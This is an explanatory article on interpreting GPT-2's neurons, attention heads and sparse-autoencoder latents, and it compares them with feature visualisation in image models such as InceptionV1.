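# Visualising what GPT-2's neurons respond to, and how far the comparison with image models holds

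## GPT-2's neurons and the visualisation of image models

Feature visualisation is a way of finding out what one part of a neural network, most often a single neuron, responds to. A researcher either searches a large collection of real inputs for those that activate that part most strongly or constructs a new input to do so. The method comes from work on networks that classify photographs. The results there are pictures, and people used them to find neurons that respond to edges, curves, wheels and the heads of dogs.

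GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues. Like image models, it contains neurons, tens of thousands in the smallest version, and researchers have tried to visualise them with the same two methods. This is harder with text than with images because a pixel's brightness can be changed gradually, but no word lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". Even when the texts that excite a neuron are easy to collect, they may not show anything like what the image studies found.

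### From text to prediction

GPT-2 takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who introduced the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), built this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from 256 single bytes and merges frequent neighbours into longer units. Without restrictions, the procedure wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between letters and punctuation but made an exception for spaces. A common word like "on" can still have four tokens, with or without a capital and with or without a space in front. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) that some neurons respond to one variant and not to another.

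Each token starts out as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, which combines an entry for the token with an entry for its position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and all the outputs so far, and a layer can remove information only by adding its negative.

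Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. It cannot use later positions, because they contain the token the model has to predict. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 attention layers.

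The MLP layer processes each position separately, so a neuron there receives information about the rest of the text only if attention heads have already added it to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a logit (a score) for each of the 50,257 tokens, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

GPT-2 learned all of this from text alone. Radford and colleagues collected web pages linked from Reddit, where each link had received at least three "karma" points from users. After removing Wikipedia pages, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

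### What a neuron computes

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. In the notation of Gurnee and colleagues, put into words, it does this:

activation = GELU(input weights · normalised stream + bias)

addition to the stream = activation × output weights

The input weights and the output weights are both vectors with as many entries as the stream, and the dot stands for the dot product. Normalising means subtracting the mean of the stream's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. (GPT-2 also applies a learned scale and shift, which researchers usually fold into the input weights and the bias.) GELU is a soft threshold, defined as GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. Its output is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative.

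Suppose the stream had only four dimensions and was (4, 0, 4, 0) at some token. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised stream is (1, −1, 1, −1). Take a neuron with input weights (1.5, −0.5, 1, 0) and a bias of −1. The dot product is 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 3. Adding the bias gives 2, so the neuron's activation is GELU(2) = 2 × 0.977 = 1.95. With output weights of (0, 0.5, −1, 0), the neuron adds (0, 0.98, −1.95, 0) to the stream. If no other neuron contributed, the stream would become (4, 0.98, 2.05, 0).

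At another token the stream might be (0, 4, 4, 0). It normalises to (−1, 1, 1, −1), the dot product is −1, the bias makes it −2, and GELU(−2) = −2 × 0.023 = −0.05, so the neuron adds almost nothing. Visualising the neuron means finding which real texts produce streams like the first one. How the neuron affects the prediction once it is active is a separate question, which depends on its output weights.

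An MLP layer in GPT-2 has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. OpenAI trained the model in four sizes, and the neuron counts follow from the widths:

| Version | Parameters (as published in 2019) | Layers | Width of the stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117 million | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Medium | 345 million | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
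| Large | 762 million | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| XL | 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

Recent papers usually give the small model 124 million parameters, although they mean the same network. The name "GPT-2" also causes confusion, because Radford and colleagues reserved it for the largest version, XL, whereas most later work on "GPT-2" uses the small one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2, meaning XL, so OpenAI announced a total of 307,200 neurons.

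### Why researchers still use a model from 2019

GPT-2 is a very weak model by the standards of 2026, but it is appealing partly because it takes very little computing power to run. The analysis in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) records 24,576 learned features for each of 300 prompts on GPT-2 small and takes about twenty minutes on a laptop. *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports more than 24,000 experiments on the small and medium versions, which would have been difficult to run on a closed commercial system. The same paper describes the model's weakness as an advantage. GPT-2 gets basic arithmetic right only some of the time, so it is easy to see when an intervention on its neurons improves the answers.

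Earlier work has also mapped parts of GPT-2. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) builds on two circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together, which other researchers had already traced in the model. One identifies the indirect object of a sentence and the other compares years. A Stanford project called Mistral trained five copies of GPT-2 small using the same recipe but different random seeds, so the copies differ from one another only by chance. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) runs 33.6 million interventions on each of these copies and on OpenAI's original. Few researchers have the compute to do that on one current model, let alone six.

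*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) likens GPT-2 small to the white mouse of biology and argues that well-tested results on it transfer easily to most large language models, because its architecture is representative. This is the weak point in the case for GPT-2, since a shared architecture makes transfer plausible but researchers still have to check it. OpenAI found that its automatic descriptions of neurons worked poorly on larger models, which is evidence against easy transfer.

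Researchers are still studying GPT-2 small. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a preprint about the model's last MLP layer, interprets 27 neurons as a kind of switching mechanism and describes the roughly 3,040 others in that layer as opaque.

### Constructing an image that excites a neuron

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) credits a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan with the idea of building an input that strongly activates a neuron. Erhan held the network's weights fixed and searched for the input of a given overall size that maximised the neuron's activation. Fixing the size matters because increasing the contrast alone can often raise the activation. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the method produced lines and curves in particular places for neurons in early layers, and whole digits for neurons in late layers.

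*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gave the technique the form that most people now associate with the name. It visualised neurons in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The method, gradient ascent, starts by running an image of random noise through the network. It then computes the derivative of the chosen neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the activation. It changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. The published images took 2,560 steps.

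A network like InceptionV1 applies the same set of weights at every position in the image, and researchers call the resulting set of identical units a channel. Most published pictures maximise the activation of a whole channel, so the preferred pattern appears all over the image. GPT-2's MLP neurons are roughly comparable, since each applies the same weights at every token. But a unit in InceptionV1 takes input from a patch of neighbouring positions, whereas a GPT-2 neuron takes input from only one position and relies on attention to bring in information from others.

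Plain gradient ascent does not work well on images. It mostly produces high-frequency noise that looks like nothing recognisable but strongly excites the neuron. If the ascent runs long enough, some of what the neuron responds to in real photographs becomes visible, but the noise still dominates. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert connect these patterns with adversarial examples, inputs altered in ways that people barely notice but that change a network's output. Part of the cause seems to be the layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling positions, which imprint a checkerboard pattern on the gradient as it passes back to the pixels. The researchers do not claim to understand the effect fully. More generally, the network learned only from photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and nothing in the objective keeps the ascent near them.

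So researchers add constraints. One kind reduces fine detail, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image a little at each step. This suppresses the noise, but also real edges, which are fine detail too. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges does slightly better. Another kind favours patterns that still excite the neuron when the image changes slightly. Before each step, the program randomly shifts the image by a few pixels (the jitter), rotates it slightly or rescales it. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place then no longer excites the neuron, while a curve or an eye still does. *Feature Visualization* used modest settings, shifting the image by up to 16 pixels and then by up to 8 more, rotating it by at most five degrees and changing its scale by at most five per cent.

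The strongest constraint is a learned prior, a second network that has learned what photographs look like and restricts the search to similar images. This produces the most lifelike pictures, but they are the hardest to interpret because a realistic dog's ear may come from either the neuron under study or the prior.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also changed the coordinates of the search. They adjusted the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that make up the image, rather than its pixels, and scaled the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy. They separated the colours in a similar way. This leaves the objective and its peaks where they were, but changes which direction counts as steepest, and so which peak the ascent reaches. The pictures improved a good deal. The researchers were not sure whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint of its own.

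Searching a dataset for images that excite a neuron is much simpler than optimising one, but the argument for optimisation is that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them. If a neuron's top photographs all show a dog against grass, we can't tell from them whether the grass matters, whereas every element of an optimised image is there because it raised the activation. But a single optimised image may show only one facet of what excites a neuron, and dataset examples show the full range, weak as well as strong. One neuron's optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes, so fur texture was a better description of what the neuron responded to. The dataset photographs broadly fit that description, and included a spoon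 with a texture and colour close to dog fur. *Don’t trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) has opened a dispute over how far optimised images should be trusted.

### InceptionV1 from early to late layers

Google Research's short companion post, *Feature Visualization* (2017), summarises the sequence as edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. The layer-by-layer appendix to the *Feature Visualization* article begins at layer 3a, after the edge filters of the first few layers, with small local textures that become more intricate in 3b. In 4a the first parts of objects appear, such as dogs' eyes, alongside patterns like rows of books on a shelf. Layer 4b has neurons for billiard balls and for trees between sky and ground. Layer 4c has neurons for wheels, palm trees, houses, and dogs, but only those on a leash. By 4d there are neurons for particular kinds of animal snout.

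The progression from simple to complex continues through the middle of the network and somewhat beyond, but then the images become less readable. Some neurons in layer 4d respond to several unrelated things. In 4e, one neuron responds to turtle shells and fretted instruments, and another to sombreros and satellite dishes, which at least look alike. Layer 5a still has quite specific subjects (candles, brass instruments, traffic lights), but its images are harder to read. In 5b, the last layer in the appendix, most images are collages that make no sense.

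The best-supported features in image models are in the early layers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the curve detectors of layer 3b. Each of these neurons responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Images optimised to excite these neurons show curves, as do the photographs that excite them. Artificial drawings of curves also excite them, while straight lines and sharp corners do so weakly if at all. As a photograph is rotated, one detector stops responding and the next starts. The incoming weights have the shape of a curve, later neurons for circles and spirals use the detectors' output, and hand-set weights based on this understanding reproduce much of the detectors' behaviour. A description of a GPT-2 neuron would need about this range of evidence to be equally secure.

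The same essay describes an exception, unit 55 of layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and not to anything they have in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. To separate such mixtures, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers. These networks are trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

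### Four claims inside the comparison

Olah and colleagues made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks in general: that features are their basic units and correspond to directions in activation space, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The claim that GPT-2's neurons are like those of image models is narrower in some respects and bolder in others. It combines four separate claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

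1. Single units carry features that a person can read.
2. Features grow from simple to complex with depth.
3. The same features recur in separately trained models.
4. Text models and image models share some features.

Testing whether a neuron is readable requires describing it in words and checking the description against texts that were not used to write it. A bad result for neurons would not refute the broader idea of Olah and colleagues, who allowed from the start that a feature may be a direction across many neurons.

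Comparing the complexity of neurons across layers requires a measure that suits text. A natural one is how much of the text a neuron's activation depends on, whether that is the current token, the few tokens before it, or the subject of the whole passage. GPT-2 may differ from InceptionV1 near the output. An image classifier outputs a category such as a breed of dog, so features that detect objects are useful in its later layers. Because GPT-2 has to predict a particular token, its last layers might well go back from broad subjects to individual words.

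GPT-2 allows an unusually clean test of recurrence because retrained copies of it are available. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations of every neuron in five copies over the same 100 million tokens and looked for each neuron's closest match in the other copies. They counted a neuron as universal if its average correlation with those matches was more than 0.5 above what a random mixture of neurons would give. In GPT-2 medium 1.23 per cent of neurons passed, and in GPT-2 small 4.16 per cent. The figure for Pythia-160M, a model from another family and closer in size to GPT-2 small, was 1.26 per cent, so on this measure GPT-2 small, the field's standard test model, is an outlier. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that universal neurons appear early in training and that most of them remain universal, especially in the later layers. These figures come from comparing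 single neurons, so they could miss a feature that two copies both represent as a direction across many neurons.

The claim about text and images is the hardest to test, because that kind of matching requires both networks to process the same input. InceptionV1 cannot process sentences and GPT-2 cannot process photographs, so any comparison has to use pairs, such as pictures with their captions. Networks trained on both text and images do not settle the matter, because their training can itself link the two. Feucht and Bau discuss a Spider-Man neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match images to captions. The neuron's discoverers compared it to brain cells reported to respond to one person in photographs, drawings and written names. GPT-2 was trained only on text, so any feature it shares with an image model would have to come from regularities in the world that appear in both text and images.

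## Choosing between neurons, attention heads and learned directions

The main candidates for visualisation in GPT-2 are the neurons of its MLP layers, its attention heads, and directions in activation space that a second network learns from GPT-2's activations. Researchers first hoped that neurons and heads would be the basic units of a language model, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Many turned to learned directions after finding that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Since 2025 a few groups have argued for going back to neurons, so the choice is open again.

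### Why a single neuron might mean something

The case for neurons starts with the activation function. Apart from a small complication in the normalisation step, the model's predictions would stay the same if we applied the same rotation to every vector in the residual stream and adjusted the weights that read from or write to the stream accordingly. So there is no particular reason for coordinate 12 of the stream to mean anything.

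The same trick fails inside an MLP layer, because GELU acts on each neuron separately. Take two neurons whose values before GELU are (2, −2). GELU turns them into (1.95, −0.05), nearly switching off the second neuron. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, it becomes (2.83, 0). GELU leaves that almost unchanged, and rotating back gives about (2, −2) instead of (1.95, −0.05). The neurons therefore form what researchers call a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture treats differently from other directions. This makes training more likely to line features up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

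Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found some support for this in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than GPT-2. They looked for the smallest set of units that could account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which doesn't pass through an activation function. They hypothesise that the privileged basis causes this difference.

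### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons do not correspond to a single feature. The InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts has counterparts in language models. The research organisation Transluce described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report "bible" neurons that are also active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

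The usual explanation is superposition. A model may need more features than it has dimensions, and it can store them anyway as overlapping directions, provided that only a few are active at once. Take three features, say French text, dates and recipes, in a stream with only two dimensions. If we spread their directions as far apart as possible, we get:

French = (1, 0)

dates = (−0.5, 0.87)

recipes = (−0.5, −0.87)

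Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. If only French is present, with a strength of 1, the stream is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero removes the two false readings. If French and dates are both present at full strength, the stream is (0.5, 0.87) and the reading for each is 0.5, half its true strength.

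This is called interference, and in this example it makes each reading equal to the feature's own strength minus half the combined strength of the other two. If a text has a date feature of strength 0.4, a French feature of strength 1 and no third feature, the date reading is −0.1 and the date would go undetected. When all three features are at full strength, the stream is (0, 0) and all three readings are zero.

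How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features occurs independently at one token in 100, at least one is present at about 3 tokens in 100, but two or more coincide at only about 3 in 10,000. Extra dimensions also help, because the dot product of two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, compared with 0.5 here.

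Superposition can also explain why neurons are polysemantic. A neuron with input weights (1, 0) and no bias would respond to French alone. One with input weights (0.5, 0.87) would receive 0.5 from French and 0.5 from dates, so it would respond to both. A layer with fewer neurons than features can't have a separate neuron for each feature.

InceptionV1's cleanest neurons are in its early layers, although *ESSI* (2026) calls such readable units the exception rather than the norm. In language models, the early layers may be less readable than the late ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that learned features rarely match single neurons in early layers and often do in late ones. One explanation they offer is that early neurons are more polysemantic. They studied Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, but there is reason to suspect the same of GPT-2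 small. A handful of curve detectors can cover every orientation, whereas GPT-2 small's vocabulary contains about sixteen tokens for every neuron in the first MLP layer, too many for each token to have its own neuron.

### What an attention pattern shows

Researchers study an attention head through its attention weights because it doesn't have a single activation to maximise. The standard display is a square grid with a row for each token whose representation the head updates and a column for each token it can take information from. Darker cells stand for larger weights, and the half above the diagonal is empty because the head can't take information from later tokens. A text of 20 tokens gives 210 weights per head, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a person can study only a few of these grids closely.

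Some heads are easy to recognise this way. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in small attention-only models, and GPT-2 small has several. In the text "the grey heron flew off, and later the grey", an induction head at the second "grey" puts most of its attention weight on "heron", the token that followed the first "grey", and raises the logit of "heron" as the next token.

It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token to the position after it, so the residual stream at "heron" contains information about "grey". The induction head uses that information to compute a key for "heron". Its query at the second "grey" matches this key, so the attention weight goes to "heron".

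A simple way to find induction heads is to give the model 20 random tokens and then repeat them. Throughout the second copy, an induction head attends to the position 19 places back, so its attention grid shows a dark stripe parallel to the diagonal. Grammar and topic can't explain the stripe, since the tokens are random.

But the grid shows only a head's attention weights and leaves out the value vectors they multiply. If one position has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, their contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5, so the position with the paler cell contributes more to the head's output. The weights in each row also have to sum to one, so a row contains dark cells even when no earlier token is relevant.

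The column labels can also mislead, because by the later layers the residual stream at "heron" contains information from other positions. A dark cell under "heron" therefore doesn't prove that the head is using the word itself. To confirm that a head is an induction head, a researcher also has to check which logits its output raises.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a separate network that researchers train on activations recorded while GPT-2 processes a large amount of text. GPT-2's own weights stay fixed. For an activation vector x, the simplest version works like this:

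latents = ReLU(encoder weights · x + encoder bias)

reconstruction = decoder weights · latents + decoder bias

loss = squared distance between x and the reconstruction + λ × sum of the latents

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. The last term in the loss is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ means fewer active latents but a less accurate reconstruction. An SAE with one latent for each of the three directions in the earlier example would turn (1, 0) into the latent activations (1, 0, 0) and reconstruct it perfectly.

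A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has almost the same structure as an MLP layer, but it is trained differently. A neuron's weights are learned by predicting the next token, while a latent's are learned by reconstructing activations with only a few latents active at once. The architecture fixes the number of neurons, but *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers choose the number of latents.

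The penalty makes activations lower than the values that would best reconstruct the input. If x is one unit along a decoder direction of length one and both biases are zero, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's activation. The loss is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews remedies, including dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each input. Large SAEs also tend to have many dead latents, which are never active. The same review reports that up to 90 per cent of latents can be dead without countermeasures, and that 7 per cent were dead in an SAE of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 with countermeasures.

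An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its latents aren't meaningful. If poetry and French always occurred together in the training text, an SAE would have no way to separate them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about any two features that always occur together. Even when the directions are fixed, several sparse combinations of them may fit the same activation equally well, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

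### The public autoencoders for GPT-2 small

The *GPT2-Small* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing language models' features, lists six SAE releases dated from December 2023 to July 2024. OpenAI made two of them, and its later release includes SAEs for attention outputs, which partly make up for what attention grids leave out. Joseph Bloom made another two, one covering the residual stream at every layer and the other for studying how latents change with the size of the SAE. Of the remaining two, one accompanied a paper on attention SAEs and the other came from Apollo Research. Bloom's SAEs for the residual stream have 24,576 latents each (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, *Semantic Regexes*, 2025), eight times the number of neurons in one of the model's MLP layers.

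Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs of different sizes, all trained on the residual stream at layer 8 with 300 million tokens of web text. Four of them show the trend:

| Latents | Average active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Replacing the stream at layer 8 with zeros makes GPT-2's predictions much worse. The last column gives the share of that damage that disappears when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the zeros. Zeros are an easy baseline to beat, and with the stream's average value as the baseline instead, the smallest SAE recovers 87.6 per cent and the largest 97.0. So the latents always leave out some of GPT-2's behaviour, and a visualisation of the latents can't show what is missing.

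The researchers also asked whether the latents are canonical, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones to see whether the reconstruction improved. Some of these latents carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 has no similar latent. When that latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger one.

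Other latents in large SAEs were combinations of latents in smaller ones. The earlier example shows why the penalty would lead to this. French and dates together give the vector (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. An SAE can represent it with two latents, each active at 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or it can learn a single latent for "dates in French", for a penalty of only λ.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one, which had 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. However, the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so it would be too strong to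 call the first SAE's latents mere sums of smaller ones. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) suggests that language models themselves build specific features by adding up groups of neurons. If so, latents may split as an SAE grows partly because of how the model works, and not just because of the penalty.

### Latents against neurons

The best argument for latents is that they are easier to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Another model wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for latents. A manual check of 50 of each also favoured latents, because the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Boggust and colleagues chose to describe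 GPT-2's latents for much the same reason, although their method would also work on neurons.

Later studies found a smaller gap. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, evaluated neurons with tests designed for SAEs. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, written descriptions predicted activations with a score of 0.78 for SAE latents and 0.71 for neurons. When the researchers kept only the ten most active neurons at each token, the neurons' score rose to 0.77. They concluded that SAEs offer a limited advantage.

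Neurons and latents look less evenly matched when compared with the researchers' own baseline. Neurons in a randomly initialised network scored 0.68 on the same test, only 0.03 below ordinary neurons but 0.10 below latents. The ten most active neurons also accounted for just 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70 per cent for the SAE. One of the researchers examined 50 neurons and 50 latents by hand, without knowing which method had produced each, and could find no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the latents.

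Shabalin and Piotrowski help explain why these comparisons disagree. In Gemma 3 4B, a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a latent's, but over the full range, neurons were noticeably harder to interpret than latents. A study that looks only at the top examples will therefore make neurons seem easier to interpret than they are.

Most of their work concerns transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, with few latents active at once. Over half of all latent activations in late layers came from latents that were close copies of single neurons. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the latents that reappeared were copies of neurons, at most of the sizes they tried. Latents that were not copies of neurons also matched the layer's actual computation poorly. These results weaken the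 case for treating latents, rather than neurons, as the model's real units.

Still, latents detected things that neurons did not. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the latent and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. In that text, the latent was active on the phrase itself in about three quarters of cases, and the neuron in almost none. On a prompt about the colour red, three polysemantic neurons were active together, and some latents combined two to four neurons into a unit specific to "red". The researchers aren't sure how far the model uses such combinations.

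Neurons have advantages that don't depend on readability. They are part of the model, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues showed that explaining a particular behaviour can also take as few neurons as latents. In their verb test, the model had to continue sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" and not "do". The researchers set every neuron outside a chosen group to its average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost completely, and setting those neurons to their averages instead nearly removed it. The result depended on a better method of estimating each neuron's effect. With the older method, latents did somewhat better.

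A small group of neurons can control one behaviour even when some of them are hard to interpret individually. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same researchers found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. One of the neurons that helped produce "Austin" had the description "words ending in 'un'". A neuron can be both useful in a circuit and polysemantic, and the researchers say that the circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

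It isn't clear how much of this applies to GPT-2. The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models have gated neurons, which multiply the results of two dot products, whereas each GPT-2 neuron applies GELU to a single dot product. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models represent more features while keeping few neurons active. If that is right, the recent results support using neurons less strongly for GPT-2 than for newer models.

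### Which unit suits which purpose

Neurons are the natural choice for questions about a specific part of GPT-2, such as how switching off part of the last MLP layer changes a prediction. Everyone who downloads the model gets the same neurons. They also make the fairest comparison with the classic pictures of InceptionV1, which show neurons and channels. Comparing GPT-2's latents with those pictures would mix up differences between text and images with differences in method, so the latents are better compared with the latents Gorton found in InceptionV1.

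Attention patterns are useful for studying where information comes from, such as how a name at the start of a passage reaches the end. A researcher should then check the head's output before concluding that a dark cell in the attention pattern matters.

Latents are the better starting point for finding a particular concept or phrase, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes. Someone who looked for "make sure" only in their smallest SAE would wrongly conclude that GPT-2 has no feature for it. Prompt searches can target either a latent or a neuron.

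SAE latents are less convenient than neurons for tracing how an MLP layer computes something. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that a latent typically combines very many neurons, each with its own activation function, so the explanation soon becomes unmanageable. Transcoders, which also exist for GPT-2, avoid this problem too. Researchers who can train a new model can also force most of its weights to be zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, this produced neurons that often correspond to natural concepts, but the models were less capable for their size.

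## Reading a neuron from the texts that excite it and the words it promotes

There are two ways to study a GPT-2 neuron without optimising anything. One is to collect the texts that activate it most, which shows what it responds to. The other is to work out from its output weights which next tokens it makes more or less likely.

### Collecting the texts

To find a neuron's dataset examples, a program cuts a corpus into passages of equal length and runs GPT-2 on each one. It records the neuron's activation at every token, ranks the passages by their highest activation, and keeps the top few. A viewer then displays those passages and colours each token more strongly the higher its activation.

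Ranking passages by their highest single activation favours those with short spikes. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.1, 0, 3.2 and 0.3 on the four tokens of one passage, and 1.5, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5 on the four tokens of another. The first passage ranks higher because its highest activation is 3.2 against 1.6, although its average is lower, at 0.9 against 1.5. Ranking by the average might work better for a neuron that tracks the subject of a whole passage.

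GPT-2 small's neurons produce about 38 million activations on a single passage of 1,024 tokens, so storing them all is impractical. Instead, the program keeps a running list of the passages that activate each neuron most strongly and discards the rest. Neuroscope, a website built by the researcher Neel Nanda, draws on about 9 billion tokens of web text for GPT-2 and shows the top 20 passages for each neuron, or about one in every 440,000.

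GPT-2 can't use later tokens, so the text after a coloured token can't have caused the activation there. That text is still worth reading because the neuron may be helping to predict it. The activation can also depend on very specific earlier text. For example, in a one-layer model that Nanda trained, one neuron responds to " the" after " love", apparently in the comments on craft blogs.

The top passages show only the extreme end of a neuron's behaviour and can mislead, so a fuller display adds passages with lower activations. If a neuron's highest activation is 10, the program might divide the range into bands of 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on, and pick a few random passages from each.

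### Choices that change the result

The corpus limits what a neuron can appear to respond to. If a researcher ran GPT-2 only on cookery blogs, every neuron's top passages would be about cooking. The natural choice is the model's own training data, but OpenAI never released GPT-2's, so Neuroscope uses OpenWebText, an open imitation of it.

The length and number of passages also limit what they can show. Neuroscope's passages are 1,024 tokens long, the most that GPT-2 can process at once. For one of GPT-2 small's SAE latents, Neuronpedia lists a setting of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, also from OpenWebText. Short passages are easier to read, but they can't show a response to something 500 tokens earlier. Together, these passages contain only about 3 million tokens, so a phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens will probably be missing.

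Web pages share a lot of text, so copies of one licence notice could fill all 20 places in a neuron's list. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but removing near-duplicates requires a rule for how much overlap to allow.

A neuron's activation on the first token of a passage depends only on that token and its position, because nothing comes before it. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, also found that most attention heads in GPT-2 small put most of their attention on the first position by default. A neuron with a high activation there may therefore be responding to the position rather than the word. The two are hard to tell apart if every passage starts at the beginning of a document, because documents tend to open in similar ways. Researchers can start passages at random points, leave the first token out of the ranking, or put the marker that separates documents in front of each passage.

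GPT-2 splits a curly apostrophe into two tokens, neither of which is a printable character, so a tool that displays text token by token may show a confusing gap in the middle of "don’t".

### The public viewers

Neuroscope has a page for every neuron in a range of models, including several sizes of GPT-2. The pages are fixed, so testing a guess about a neuron on new text requires running the model separately.

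OpenAI's viewer covers GPT-2 XL and shows each neuron's activations next to GPT-4's description. OpenAI also published the underlying data, with one file of activations per neuron. Bills and colleagues list among their contributions an interface for the weights that connect neurons, which can't be seen in the top passages.

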